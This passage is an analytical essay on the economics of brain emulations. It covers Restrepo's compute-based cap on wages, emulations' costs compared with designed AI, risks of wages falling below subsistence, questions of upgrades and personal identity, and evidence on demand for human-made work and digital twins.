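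Restrepo explains that AI would eventually take on every kind of bottleneck work, even though comparative advantage might seem to leave some of it to people. Compute keeps growing and the number of people doesn't, so if people alone did some of this work, its output would stay fixed while the output of machines grew. To keep growing, the economy has to put compute into every bottleneck. Similarly, when a very large country trades with a small one, the large country ends up making both goods, and its costs set their relative price.

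People can still do bottleneck work alongside machines, earning *A* × α(ω) an hour. They earn less than the cap in supplementary work that firms leave to people. Firms don't automate that work because the large supply of workers keeps wages too low to justify using compute.

The labour share, the part of total income paid for work, then tends to zero even if nobody's pay falls. In an economy whose only inputs are compute and four billion workers, each replaceable by 16 H100s, it would take 64 billion H100s to replace the whole workforce. Wages are at most half of all income when the world has 64 billion H100-equivalents of compute, and about 1% when it has 6.4 trillion. The world's compute is probably still in the tens of millions of H100-equivalents, so this limit is a long way off.

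Wages can rise even as labour's share of income falls, because workers may be getting a smaller part of a much larger total. Autor and Kausik (2026) estimate in *Resolving the automation paradox* that the fall in labour's share accounted for 16% of American real wage growth between 1954 and 2019. But people had to run the machines throughout that period, so the estimate is weak evidence about an economy where machines run without people.

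### An emulation in Restrepo's economy

Restrepo doesn't consider brain emulations as workers, so what follows is an extension of his model and not one of his results. Let *e* be the compute that an emulation needs for one unit of work. What it produces is worth at most *A* × α(ω), and running it costs *A* × *e*. It covers its costs only if

*e* ≤ α(ω)

The price of compute cancels out, as in the earlier cost comparison. *e* can't be less than α(ω), because α(ω) is the least compute any machine needs to do the work, and an emulation is one of those machines. If some designed AI needs less compute than the emulation, the emulation runs at a loss. If no machine needs less, *e* equals α(ω), and the emulation can earn at most its running cost.

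Hanson's result is that emulations break even in this way. If emulations can do a job before any designed AI can, α(ω) for that job drops from infinity to *e*. Copying then pulls the wage down to the cost of the hardware, as when the lawyer's wage fell from $50 an hour to $5. Hanson expects labour's share of income to rise in such an economy, whereas in Restrepo's formula it falls to zero. Both could be describing the same economy, because Hanson counts an emulation's pay as wages, while Restrepo's accounts would count it as income from compute.

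Comparative advantage helps a biological human because her work uses no compute. An emulation needs compute, as its rivals do. Owning the chips wouldn't solve this, because an emulation that ran on its own 20,000 H100s and worked for $32 an hour would give up the $40,000 an hour it could earn by renting them out.

Chips that could run emulations but not AI would be a partial exception. Once built, they would have no better use, so an emulation could rent them for whatever it earned. But nobody would build more unless the rent covered the cost, and the factories and electricity these chips need could be used for chips that run AI instead.

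Firms leave some supplementary work to people because automating it isn't worth the compute. An emulation uses compute too, so running one to do that work wouldn't be worthwhile either, unless customers insist on a human or a copy of one.

Now suppose that one AI on 16 H100s does exactly one person's job, so that α(ω) is 16 chips. A biological human and an emulation of that person can then each earn up to $32 an hour, but the central estimate of the emulation's cost in *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* is $40,000 an hour. To break even, the emulation would have to shrink from 20,000 chips to 16, a factor of 1,250. At 15 chips, it would cost $30 an hour and initially make a profit of $2. But because it would be the cheapest machine for the job, its owners would add copies until the price of the work fell to $30 an hour, which would also become the limit on the biological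 human's pay.

A limit on copying could keep emulations profitable. Suppose a job takes AI 30,000 chips and an emulation 20,000, and the law allows only a hundred emulations. If clients want more of the work than those hundred and the available biological humans can do, AI does the rest, and its cost of $60,000 an hour sets the price. Each emulation then earns $20,000 an hour more than it costs to run. This extra income, which economists call a rent, would go to whoever held the right to run the copies, which need not be the emulations themselves. The rent also depends on the job taking AI more compute than simulating a whole brain, and current AI gives little reason to expect many such jobs.

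Better algorithms for designed AI would make emulations worse off. Suppose they cut α(ω) to a tenth of its old value for every type of work. Each chip can now do ten times as much, so *A* rises tenfold and the cap *A* × α(ω) doesn't change. The biological human's wage still buys as much as before. But the emulation needs the same number of chips, and each could now produce ten times as much for someone else, so its running cost, measured in goods, rises tenfold.

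### How soon the cap would bind

Compute is not abundant yet. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* estimates that the memory shipped for AI chips through 2027 could simultaneously run 33 to 171 million agents based on frontier models. Even the higher figure is about one agent for every fifty people alive, though efficient open models would allow billions of agents.

Compute can also be a larger expense than staff. Bryan Catanzaro, a vice president at Nvidia, said in April 2026 that for his team "the cost of compute is far beyond the costs of the employees", according to Fortune (2026). His team works on deep learning and presumably spends much of that money on experiments that no employee could do by hand. The remark shows that compute is expensive enough for its alternative uses to matter, but not that AI costs more than people for the same work.

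In *Discussion*, a reply to Restrepo's chapter, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) doubt that the supply of compute will keep growing as it has. Microprocessors improved by 52% a year between 1994 and 2003 but by only 4% a year between 2015 and 2018. They also cite a study of jobs that computer vision could already do, which found that people would stay cheaper for decades even if the cost of automation halved every year.

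Their other evidence is out of date. Their example of a task that AI could do only with vastly more compute is ARC-AGI-2, a test of working out unfamiliar rules. The best AI then scored 16% and the average person 62%, but AI systems have since scored far above 16%. Costs have also fallen much faster than by half each year. On five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games, Epoch AI finds that the price of a given level of AI performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. Automating whole jobs is harder than doing well on benchmarks, but a delay of decades now looks unlikely for most desk work.

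A delay would help biological humans, who could keep earning more than the cap until enough machines were running, but it wouldn't help emulations, because scarce compute would be expensive for them too.

Physical work also raises the cap on people's wages. Restrepo assumes that machines can control whatever equipment a job needs, and where necessary he counts energy together with compute. But a robot is an extra expense that a biological worker doesn't need. If a plumbing robot rented for a hypothetical $50 an hour, replacing a plumber would cost $82 an hour instead of $32, and the plumber could earn up to that. An emulated plumber would need the same robot, bringing its cost to $40,050 an hour. With the robot included for both, the emulation would cost about 490 times as much as the AI instead of 1,250 times, but the gap in dollars would be the same.

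### Could wages fall below what a person needs to live?

If the cost of replacing a person fell 13-fold in a year, a wage cap of $32 an hour would fall to about $2.50. Someone who worked eight hours a day would earn at most about $20. This need not be a disaster if the same AI made everything that person bought, because prices would fall too. The danger is with goods that depend on something AI can't make more of. Food, for example, needs land and energy, which data centres also use.

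Restrepo argues that workers as a group can't end up worse off than they were before AI. If a small, representative group of them moved to a zone without AI and produced things as people used to, they would earn their old wages. If those wages were more than the group had been adding to the AI economy, the move would raise total output. But competitive markets already arrange production so that no move can raise output, so total wages with AI must be at least as high as they were without it.

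"Without it" means an economy with no compute. Wages today already reflect decades of partial automation, and Thompson and colleagues consider it unclear whether moving to full automation would help workers. They point out that wages have fallen in the past when machines took over the most expert parts of a job. Restrepo's proof also concerns total wages, so some workers could lose while others gain. He acknowledges that the proof fails if people and AI compete for other scarce resources, though he expects AI to expand the supply of land and energy. The people in the zone would have to bid against the AI economy for their fields, and a colony of emulations would also have to bid for computers.

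Korinek and Suh (2024) reach a more pessimistic result in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*. In their model, automation at first raises wages by making the economy more productive. But as machines take over more tasks, workers crowd into the remaining ones, and wages eventually collapse until a unit of labour earns no more than a unit of capital. In a simulation where machines can do everything after twenty years, wages collapse before then. The size of the collapse is much less certain than the mechanism, because it depends on parameters that economists have fitted to economies that still need people.

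In Korinek and Suh's "business-as-usual" scenario, some tasks always remain for people and wages rise forever. When they add a resource in fixed supply, such as minerals, that accounts for a tenth of all income, wages instead peak after about ten years and fall to the return on capital by about year twenty-five.

Matthew Barnett makes a similar argument about land in Epoch AI's article on wages below subsistence. He adds land, *W*, to the production function:

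*Y* = *AL*<sup>*a*</sup>*K*<sup>*b*</sup>*W*<sup>*c*</sup>, with *a* + *b* + *c* = 1

Here *A* is again the level of technology, and *L* includes the work of AI. Suppose *a* is 0.6, *b* is 0.3 and *c* is 0.1, and AI multiplies both labour and capital by a thousand while the amount of land stays the same. Output rises about 500-fold. The wage falls by half, because each worker has a thousandth as much land. The rent of land rises about 500-fold, so an hour's wage rents a thousandth as much land as before.

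Better technology can make up for the lower wage, and in this example doubling *A* would be enough. But rents would rise in the same proportion, so wages would still buy a thousandth as much land. Whether people could afford to eat would then depend on how much land and energy it took to feed them, and AI might reduce both a great deal.

Rents don't have to rise, though. *Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition* (2026) models an economy with one automated good and one good in fixed supply, and finds that automation raises the rent on the fixed good only if people spend less on the automated one. Suppose households spend $400 a month on automated goods and the price falls to a tenth of what it was. If they buy five times as much, they spend $200 and have another $200 to bid for housing. If they buy twenty times as much, they spend $800 and have less left for housing than before. This objection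 works less well against Barnett's argument, because in his model land is an input to production as well as something people want.

He expects technological progress to keep wages up for some years after AGI, but not for ever. If productivity grew 1% a year for 30,000 years, it would multiply by about 10<sup>129</sup>, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Once progress slows, adding more AIs to a fixed amount of land and energy pushes wages down. In past farming societies, wages couldn't stay below subsistence because people starved, which made labour scarce again. If AI can do all the work, starvation no longer makes labour scarce, so wages can fall to the cost of running an AI, which could be much less than the cost of feeding a person.

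In January 2025, Barnett put the chance of human wages falling below subsistence at about one in three within twenty years and two in three within a hundred. He presents both as guesses. He believes technology is still far from its physical limits, so those limits support only a long-run forecast. The twenty-year figure depends more on his other worry, that AIs could multiply much faster than the factories, roads and railways they would work with. But AI would also help build those, so the one-in-three estimate has weaker support than the argument about land.

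Something similar happened to horses, which were still indispensable on American farms and roads in 1910. By 1960 their number had fallen by 85%, according to *Learning more from horse employment history*. Korinek points out that horses and people had comparative advantages throughout, and still do. But in most cases, the work a horse did relatively well was no longer worth its feed and stabling. *On comparative advantage and AGI* concludes more generally that no economic law guarantees people as many jobs as they want, or pay above any particular level.

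The economist Wassily Leontief compared workers to horses in the early 1980s, when American unemployment passed 10%. Most economists now dismiss the comparison because unemployment has generally stayed far below that level since and median real wages haven't fallen, but production still needed people throughout that period. In a talk summarised in *The economics of transformative AI*, Korinek says that new technology created jobs because people were the bottleneck, and that it won't necessarily keep doing so.

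The comparison with horses fits emulations better than it fits biological humans, and it may even understate how badly emulations would fare. Horses ate hay, which tractors couldn't use, but the chips and electricity that run an emulation could run its competitors instead. Biological humans, unlike horses, can own the machines that replace them. In *Life after work*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) expect wages to collapse, possibly to below subsistence, but still think most people will probably live far better than they do now, because wages are only one source of income.

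## Could an emulation be upgraded to keep up, and would it still be a copy of a person?

An emulation could be changed after the scan, and some supporters of uploading expect large improvements. In *Mind Uploading*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2014) thinks people who want to match the speed and capacity of machines will probably have to give up their biological brains entirely. They could replace the brain part by part, or scan it into a computer and then enhance the emulation.

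Eon Systems, the company behind the virtual fly, states a similar hope in the title of its home page, *Brain emulation so humans can flourish in a world with superintelligence*. The company also promises, on its page *Upload the Human*, that digital minds will "never get sick or die, and upgrade at will", because every cell in them is digital.

An emulation would be easier to experiment on than a living brain, in which nobody can strengthen ten thousand synapses, see what happens and then reverse the change. The emulation's operator could try that on a spare copy and delete the copy if it went wrong. Even *a case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*, an essay against the research, accepts that a finished emulation could raise its own intelligence by modifying itself.

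Eon expects the price of an upload to fall from $7 million to $100,000 within a few years. The company compares this with the falling cost of reading a genome, so the price apparently covers only making the copy. At the central estimate of $40,000 an hour, running it for two and a half hours would cost another $100,000.

### Upgrades that leave the person alone

Critics of the plan argue that an unchanged emulation is too expensive to compete, and that one changed enough to compete may no longer be a copy of anyone. Belkin makes the first point by comparing the use of an emulation to doing long division by brain.

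Some upgrades clearly don't change the person. The operator can run the lawyer's copy faster, start a second one, or restart her every morning from a rested state. Binder estimates that running her faster on the same 20,000 chips makes each hour of her work at most five times cheaper. Restarting her rested might make her several times more productive. A designed AI that runs on 16 chips starts out more than a thousand times cheaper. To close the rest of the gap, engineers would have to alter the brain itself or find a much smaller program that behaves like it.

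It is unclear how much an upgrade could change an emulation before it stopped being a copy of a person. According to an article from MIT's McGovern Institute, scientists don't agree on what "good enough" means for a digital model of a person, even one that hasn't been upgraded. Many employers wouldn't care, because a firm that can edit its emulated bookkeepers wants accurate accounts and gains nothing by preserving a bookkeeper's interest in sailing.

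### Compressing an emulation

A much smaller program that still behaved like the lawyer would avoid the dilemma. Engineers already shrink AI models by distillation, which means training a small network to reproduce what a large one does. They could record the full emulation as it runs and train a smaller network on the recordings. To fit on 16 chips instead of 20,000, the copy would have to be 1,250 times smaller.

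How well this works depends partly on what they can record. If the brain divides cleanly into regions, they can train a small network for each region on the signals that enter and leave it. A whole brain would supply tens of billions of these signals every second. If it doesn't divide cleanly, they may have to learn from behaviour alone, and a person speaks only two or three words a second. The result would be hard to distinguish from an imitation trained on an unusually thorough record of the lawyer's life.

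Binder guesses that engineers could capture the next few seconds of a person's responses fairly easily. Capturing years of development would be much harder. A small network might learn how the lawyer answers a rude email today, but her answer ten years from now will depend on the cases she loses, the people she meets and the beliefs she forms before then. To learn how she changes, the engineers may need to watch the full emulation live through those years.

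Running the emulated lawyer through ten years of experience to produce training data would be slow and expensive. At twice human speed, it would take five calendar years and cost about $1.75 billion, because the twenty thousand chips it needs rent for about $350 million a year. Running ten copies at once for a tenth of the time wouldn't produce the same data, because each copy would only live through her first year. Binder also considers putting someone through years of life to produce training data a serious moral concern.

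A compressed copy might therefore do well in a job where each day's work is independent of the last, but badly in one that requires it to develop over time. Binder couldn't determine how far an emulation could be compressed, and nobody has a human emulation to test. Engineers can also compress designed AI, so even a copy compressed 1,250-fold could face competitors that had been compressed too.

### Making an emulation more intelligent

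Engineers may be able to copy a brain without a theory of how it produces intelligence, but upgrading the copy would be harder. Even if they could change every synapse, they might not know which ones to change. Similarly, a programmer can make an old program run faster by moving it to a new computer, but can't safely add a feature without understanding the code. Hanson told Horgan, in *When Simulations Replace Reality*, that emulations would inherit even their desires from the "spaghetti code" that evolution gave humans.

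Small chemical changes affect how people think and feel. Common antidepressants alter how people process emotions, sedatives such as Valium make it harder to form memories, and a difference of one amino acid in a single enzyme measurably affects cognitive style. Binder argues that making someone much smarter would be a far larger intervention, and that its effects would probably be harder to interpret than the effects of changing an AI whose designers control its structure.

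This evidence shows that personality is easy to disturb, but not that disturbing it creates a different person. We still treat people who start taking antidepressants as the same people, both legally and socially. Patients can also lose large amounts of brain tissue and still think and speak. The practical danger is that an upgrade could have unpredictable effects. It might make the lawyer brilliant at contracts but indifferent to her clients, and it might take a year for anyone to notice.

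Eon says a digital human is "aligned by definition", meaning it has human values because it is human, but this applies at best to a copy that hasn't yet been upgraded.

Bostrom (2004), in *The Future of Human Evolution*, suggests that an upload could make a "safety pact", giving someone it trusts the power to reverse its modifications. This could be an unmodified copy of itself, with a fixed period in which to object. At human speed, a forty-hour review by the unmodified copy would cost $1.6 million. The review would also get harder with each upgrade, because the unmodified copy would be judging a mind that understood more than it did and could probably argue better.

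Someone less cautious would upgrade faster. Shulman's superorganism, whose members accept deletion, could try thousands of changes on its copies and keep only the best. Whatever it learned could also help its competitors. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* argues that partial progress in emulation would probably speed up AI. Upgrades probably would too, because once engineers know why a change makes a brain smarter, they can try the idea in an AI that doesn't need the rest of the brain.

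### Replacing a mind piece by piece

Engineers could replace parts of a brain they don't understand instead of improving it. In *Pigs in Cyberspace*, Moravec describes how competition would push a copied human towards such replacements. The copy first gives up her simulated body and the parts of her mind that interpret the senses. Simpler programs replace them and give her roughly the same experience. She still perceives the computer network as places, colours, smells and faces, but the computer represents only the details she notices.

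She is now cheaper to run, but AIs that work with the data directly still have the advantage. So she buys programs from them to replace more and more of her innermost mental processes, until her thinking retains no trace of her original body. Moravec imagines that the resulting mind would have wonderful clarity and breadth but "could in no sense be considered any longer human".

A rough calculation suggests how much of her brain she could keep while using no more chips than a designed AI, if she saves chips in proportion to the share she replaces and the replacement programs need no chips themselves. If the whole brain needs 20,000 chips and the AI needs 16, she can keep 0.08% of it. Keeping 1% would take 200 chips, more than twelve times as many as the AI uses. Even the figures most favourable to emulations, which put the original gap at twentyfold, let her keep only 5%. A competitive emulation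 would therefore have very little of the original brain left, unless the brain could be compressed well or clients would pay extra for the part that remained.

Bostrom extends this to a whole economy in his scenario "The Mindless Outsourcers". Engineers learn to isolate single faculties of uploaded minds as modules and connect them to modules from other minds. Modules that follow a common standard work together more easily and earn more, so minds become standardised. An upload stops doing arithmetic because it can buy time from a specialist firm. Later it hires a language module to put its thoughts into words, and finally an executive module to examine its goals and manage its assets.

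Some uploads would rather do their own thinking, which Bostrom compares to growing your own vegetables or knitting your own cardigans as a hobby. These uploads would enjoy it, but they would be less efficient than the others and lose out over time. Eventually, there might be no niche for a mind built like a human one.

Bostrom allows that a mathematics module might have to be tailored to a particular language module, and that both might have to fit the same executive module. The most efficient minds would then combine about as many abilities as a human mind does. But he sees no compelling reason to be confident of this, because human minds may be the best design only under the constraints of human neurology.

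He also mentions economists' research on firm size, which deals with a similar problem. A company does a job itself when finding, instructing and checking a contractor would cost more. Likewise, the lawyer would do better to keep her own legal reasoning if explaining a legal problem to a hired module took longer than solving it.

The development of AI since 2004 gives Bostrom's caveat some support. In his scenario, separate firms sell arithmetic, language and judgement, but a single language model now offers all three. Hanson's account of the brain as a tangled package also supports it. But a designed AI can also have a human-sized bundle of abilities. And if the parts of a brain can't be separated, the lawyer can't replace the expensive ones one at a time, so she stays whole and still costs $40,000 an hour.

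### Does gradual change preserve the person?

People change throughout their lives without becoming someone else. *Six wild ideas for perpetuating your mind* (2026) points out that they forget most of what they have experienced and are still themselves at 70. An emulation might also remain the same person if it were upgraded slowly enough.

The FAQ on Cold Takes uses a version of a well-known philosophical thought experiment about slow change. Surgeons replace one neuron with an electronic device that does exactly the same job, then another, until none of the original neurons remain. Chalmers argues that the person would behave as before at every stage and need not notice anything. It is hard to believe that consciousness would vanish when one particular neuron was replaced, or fade while the person sincerely reported that nothing had changed. The AI researcher Marcus Hutter goes further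 in a personal remark in *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012), saying he is confident that both slow and fast uploading preserve identity.

But this experiment replaces each part with an exact equivalent, while an upgrade replaces it with something that works differently. Moravec's essay describes both. He says a person's thoughts and awareness continue when electronics gradually replace her failing brain tissue, but that she stops being human when programs bought from AIs gradually replace her ways of thinking. So a gradual move to a computer could preserve the person even if a gradual upgrade did not.

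Small losses also add up. If each upgrade preserved 95% of what matters about a person (an invented figure), only about 36% would be left after twenty upgrades, even if no single upgrade looked alarming. Ordinary change over a lifetime may do something similar, but it takes decades, and employers don't choose its direction.

Whether the person survives depends on which theory of identity is right. Chalmers describes three.

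- Biological theories require the brain or the living body to survive, so a destructive scan kills the person before any upgrade begins.
- Psychological theories require continuity of memory and other mental states, which a slow upgrade might preserve.
- Closest-continuer theories hold that a person survives as whichever later being is most closely related to them.

Under closest-continuer theories, if the lawyer's emulation keeps an unmodified copy of itself running as an overseer, as a precaution, that copy is presumably the closest continuer and the upgraded mind is someone else. Chalmers leans towards a psychological theory, but is unsure enough that he would hesitate before a destructive upload.

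The same doubt applies to who owns property. In another of Chalmers's examples, a man called Dave survives being scanned, which leaves both the original, BioDave, and a digital copy, DigiDave. Most people would say that BioDave keeps Dave's possessions. A court might likewise leave the shares with an old copy rather than give them to its upgraded version.

If courts accepted that gradual change preserves the person, the upgraded mind would keep what the original owned and so pass the ownership test. It would pass the wage test only if the upgrades made it about as cheap and capable as designed AI. Such a ruling wouldn't help emulations that couldn't afford upgrades or people who stayed biological.

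### Are people already outsourcing their minds?

People already rely on their phones to remember phone numbers and on calculators to do arithmetic, and few think it makes them less themselves. On this view, an emulation that consulted an AI a thousand times a day would be doing more of what people already do.

The comparison to a calculator works as long as the person still does something with the answers. A lawyer who uses software to check her cross-references still decides what to advise. Bostrom's executive module would take over that decision too, which goes beyond how people have used calculators.

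An emulation that outsourced everything except its decisions could pass the ownership and influence tests. The fee for drafting would go to whoever ran the drafting AI, so the emulation would pass the wage test only if clients paid enough for its decisions to cover its running cost. A biological lawyer could use the same AI and make the same decisions without renting 20,000 chips, so this reply gives people little reason to upload. An emulation might gain from a direct link to the AI, which could be much faster than reading a screen, but somebody would first have to work out how to write a legal argument into a brain.

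### Does a descendant's success count as one's own?

Some people accept that the final mind would be someone else and don't consider this a failure. In a passage quoted in *Superintelligence 18*, a discussion guide to Bostrom's book, Hanson compares people who reject such descendants to parents who disown a child. He points out that foragers despised the ways of farmers, and that farmers despised the ways of industrial society. He asks people to study their descendants' lives from the descendants' point of view before deciding whether to reject them, though he admits that some may still be right to do so. The biologist Michael Levin, quoted in *A path to human autonomy*, argues that every species dies out or changes into another, so people should ask what they would like to be replaced by.

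In October 2026, Elon Musk wrote on X that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be a great success for a "biological bootloader". A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer and then hands over to the main system. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called the post terrifying and took it to mean that Musk was ready to replace humans with machines. *Would the Singularity Foment War?* (Torres, 2026) quotes both in responding to the idea that machines should replace people.

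Musk's remark also makes this reply harder to use as a defence of uploading. If any superintelligence that humanity starts can count as its descendant, designed AI qualifies, and nobody needs to scan a brain. An upgraded emulation has a better claim to be a descendant only if something of the original person survives in it. Bostrom adds that success means little if the descendants aren't conscious, because a rich and complex civilisation could then have nobody in it to benefit.

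The descendant might pass every economic test, since it could earn a wage, own assets and make decisions, and many descendants together could receive much of the world's income. But if it no longer behaves as the lawyer would, it is a designed AI that was developed from a copy of her. She has no more claim to its wages than to a grandchild's salary, unless a law or contract gives her a share.

One commenter on *Superintelligence 18* proposes a law of roughly that kind. It would treat a person and all their copies, including modified ones, as a single "citizen unit" with a fixed number of votes and a basic income. Each unit would have to support its own copies. A lawyer who never upgraded might then live on what her upgraded copies earned, passing the ownership test without working. Another commenter asks how much a copy must change before it may leave its unit, and the first suggests a yearly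 quota of departures, set by how fast the economy grows. Such a rule would be hard to maintain, since the copies that earned the most would have the most to gain by leaving.

Minds that don't upgrade could also live on their own investments. Bostrom writes that minds outcompeted by others might lose their resources and die out, or might keep their numbers while their share of the world's wealth shrinks. Suppose a group of emulations starts with 10% of all wealth in an economy where capital doubles every year. Everyone else reinvests everything, but the group spends half of its returns on running its members and things they enjoy. After ten years the group is about 58 times richer and owns about 0.6% of the total. It passes the ownership test easily, though its share of world income is now very small. This assumes that the other minds respect its property, and Bostrom doubts they would in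 the long run.

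## Is there work that only a human, or a copy of one, could do?

In Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026), the economist Philip Trammell calls goods "human-intrinsic" when part of what people pay for is that a human provides them. Unlike a client ordering a contract, who cares about the document itself, a couple who book a particular singer for their wedding care who is singing, and a better voice from a loudspeaker wouldn't satisfy them. People might still buy human-intrinsic goods from humans even if AI could produce them better and more cheaply.

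An emulation would have a human mind, but buyers who want a service from a human might not accept it as one, because it has no body and its operator can copy it. It would also cost far more to run than an AI, and it would have to compete with people who have bodies and with language models that imitate people cheaply.

### Company and care

Restrepo doubts that the human touch protects even therapists' jobs from automation. He imagines an AI that does everything the world's best therapists do, knows the patient perfectly and never gets tired, and asks whether anyone would still insist on a human. He also asks whether parents would keep a sick child away from a superhuman diagnostic system because it lacked the human touch. He assumes that "quantity has a quality all its own", so enough computing can make up for whatever a machine lacks. On this view, the human touch makes a job expensive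 but not impossible to automate.

The example of the child is convincing because the parents want a cure. Therapy is a less clear case because some patients want relief from anxiety, which an AI may provide, while others want another person to know what happened to them. An AI can't give them that, however much computing power it has, unless they come to regard it as a person.

A survey in *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) asked about 2,400 people what they would pay each month for AI help. The median was $8.99 for help at work and $2 for mental health and emotional support, the lowest of any category. This is weak evidence that people prefer humans for such support, since they may expect emotional support from a chatbot to be free.

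The economist Alex Imas, in *What will be scarce?*, is more optimistic about human work. He expects that as AI makes other things cheap, people will spend more on what he calls the relational sector, which includes teaching, nursing, therapy and hospitality. By his count, it has nearly 50 million American jobs. One of his examples is Starbucks, which automated much of its coffee-making, decided this was a mistake, and is now hiring more baristas per shop. But relational jobs also include tasks that machines might do better, such as giving injections or explaining fractions, and nobody knows how many of the 50 million jobs would remain if they did.

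An emulated nurse might remember being ill herself, and some patients would count her sympathy as human. Others would want someone to hold their hand, and she would need a robot to do that. But a hospital could hire a biological nurse for a tiny fraction of the $40,000 an hour that Binder estimates an emulation would cost to run. Emulations would therefore find almost no work in general care and companionship as long as biological people are willing to do it.

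### Art and sport

Chess is the standard example of human work that survived better machines. In *What will remain for people to do*, Susskind recalls that IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Kasparov then hoped that a player and a computer together would stay ahead of a computer alone. They did not, but chess between people thrived, and by late 2022 the New York Times was comparing its popularity to that of 1972, when Bobby Fischer played Boris Spassky. Susskind argues that chess stayed popular because spectators enjoy watching people push against human limits.

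An emulated chess player would escape some human limits. Running at double speed, she would have two minutes to think for every minute on the clock, and her operator could restore her to a rested state before each game. Officials would also have to search her software for a hidden chess program. Emulations might get their own league, but biological players already give today's audience what it wants.

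People say they value art made by humans. *Struggle Premium* (2026) reports that 72.9% of respondents would pay more for creative work made by a human. Columbia Business School's *Why AI Art Leaves Us Unimpressed* describes five studies in which people felt less awe, and in turn less empathy, when they believed AI had made a work. NIM, a German market research institute, found a similar bias in a study of books, though it was weaker for nonfiction than for fiction.

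The preference for human work looks much weaker when money or effort is at stake. Abel and Johnson gave 654 people the start of a short story and told some of them that AI had written it. Those readers rated the story lower, but they spent as long reading it as the others did and were willing to give up as much pay, or do as much dull transcription work, to read the ending. This was true even of the 36% who said they valued human writing more.

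In *Creative destruction*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) built a small market in computer games, with 1,025 participants across three studies. Each human designer started from a plain game and improved it by sending three rounds of instructions to an AI coding agent, testing the result after each round. For comparison, a language model sent the same agent a single message without testing the result. Buyers then named the most they would pay, up to a dollar, to play the improved game instead of the plain one for at least a minute. A random draw set the price, so buyers had no reason to misstate what the game was worth to them.

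Buyers in the first study offered 47 cents on average for the AI's games and 37 cents for the humans' games, a gap of 0.31 standard deviations. Professionals from creative industries did better than amateurs but still fell 0.16 standard deviations short of the AI. The AI's lead was almost the same whether or not buyers knew who had designed each game, at 6.0 cents when they knew and 6.8 cents when they didn't.

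This is the best evidence against a general preference for human work, because people spent real money. But a calculation from the reported p-value does not rule out a human premium of almost 7 cents. "Human-made" also meant that a stranger had typed instructions to an AI, which is very different from a person singing at a wedding. Conlon and Schwardmann themselves doubt that the result extends to superstar markets such as music, and say that buyers might care more if they knew the designer.

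Sales figures from a real market seem to favour humans. Rogelberg (2026), in *‘Buyers aren’t yet opening their wallets’*, reports on CGTrader, a site that sells digital 3D models to architects and game designers. AI-made models were one in six of those uploaded, but accounted for 2.6% of sales and about 1.1% of revenue. The company's chief executive says customers find human-made models better. If so, the human advantage will disappear when AI improves.

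Buyers who prefer human work also need to know which work is human. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Beauty Is Human*, analysed an online test in which 11,123 people judged whether humans or AI had made each of 50 pictures. People were 22.1 percentage points more likely to judge a picture human-made if they had chosen it as their favourite. Even among the people most hostile to AI art, at least a third chose an AI picture as their favourite and believed a human had made it. Without reliable labels, people who prefer human art can still buy AI art without knowing it.

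*Human-Provenance Verification should be Treated as Labor Infrastructure in AI-Saturated Markets* (2026) concludes that labels of human origin raise what people will pay only in "bounded domains". It finds no systematic evidence yet that human labour in general is becoming a status good, something people want because it is expensive.

None of these experiments covered emulations. The closest evidence comes from an auction of art prints that Imas ran with Graelin Mandel. Being the only copy added 44% to the value of a human-made print but only 21% to one made with AI. Imas attributes the difference to people seeing anything AI makes as reproducible, however few copies exist. An emulated painter could make a single print, but her operator could run a thousand copies of her and have each make another. Buyers might therefore treat her work more like an AI's, even if her mind was entirely human.

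### One particular person

Emulations have their best prospects where buyers want a particular person. An AI that sings better doesn't satisfy someone who wants to hear a specific singer. The emulation also doesn't have to compete with the biological original, at least at first, because the scan destroys the brain.

The emulated singer's fans could easily cover her running cost. If she cost $40,000 an hour to run and 100,000 people watched her give a one-hour concert online, the computing would cost 40 cents per viewer. A famous enough emulation could therefore pass the wage test even at that hourly cost.

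A company might want to consult a copy of its dead founder. An hour each week would cost about $2 million a year, which a large firm could afford. A superintelligent AI would give better advice, so the firm would mainly be paying for the trust that staff and investors had in the founder. They might lose that trust if the copy's advice was repeatedly worse than the AI's.

Selling conversations with emulations to grieving relatives would be much harder. A widow who talked to her husband's emulation for ten minutes a week would pay almost $350,000 a year, for less than nine hours of his time. She alone would decide whether he counted as her husband. But she could also pay a few dollars to talk to a language model that imitated him.

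### How good are the imitations?

A "digital twin" is a language model that answers as a particular person would. In a 2024 study, researchers interviewed more than 1,000 people for two hours each, gave the transcripts to a language model, and asked it to answer surveys as those people. According to *Synthetic Personalities* (2026), the twins scored 0.83 on the General Social Survey, a long-running American opinion survey. A score of 1 would mean that a twin matched a person's answers as well as the person did when asked again later. Models given only each person's demographic details scored 0.74. The twins scored 0.66 on economic games.

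A larger dataset, Twin-2K-500, used 2,058 people's written answers to more than 500 questions. Its twins scored 0.88 on the same kind of scale. But these early tests relied mostly on well-known questions, which might already have been in the models' training data.

Peng, Gui and colleagues (*Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, 2025) therefore invited people from that dataset back for 19 new studies and compared their answers with their twins' on 164 measures. Accuracy is one minus the average error as a share of the scale's range, so a twin that answers 6 when the person answered 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 scores 0.83. The correlation shows whether people who answered higher than others had twins that also did.

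| What the model knew about the person | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to over 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Nothing | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| Random answers, with no model | 0.629 | 0.001 |

Giving the twins hundreds of a person's answers made them hardly more accurate than giving them a handful of facts such as age, income and religion. The correlation between the twins' answers and the people's own did improve, but only to 0.2, which Peng and colleagues point out is about as strong as the link between height and intelligence. The twins also relied on stereotypes and behaved more rationally than the people they imitated.

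*Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) found a similar problem when models scored people's personalities from their writing. A model can make small errors on most people by giving everyone a score near the average, without using any information about them individually. Many of the models did roughly this. GPT-4 did better, but only for some traits.

Today's imitations would therefore be poor substitutes for the founder, whose firm wants to know how an unusual person would decide a new question. They might do better for the singer, because she has left thousands of hours of recordings, far more than a questionnaire holds, and many fans would be content with new songs in her voice. The widow might enjoy an imitation of her husband until she mentioned a holiday he had never written about, because only an accurate emulation could remember it.

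### Judges and representatives

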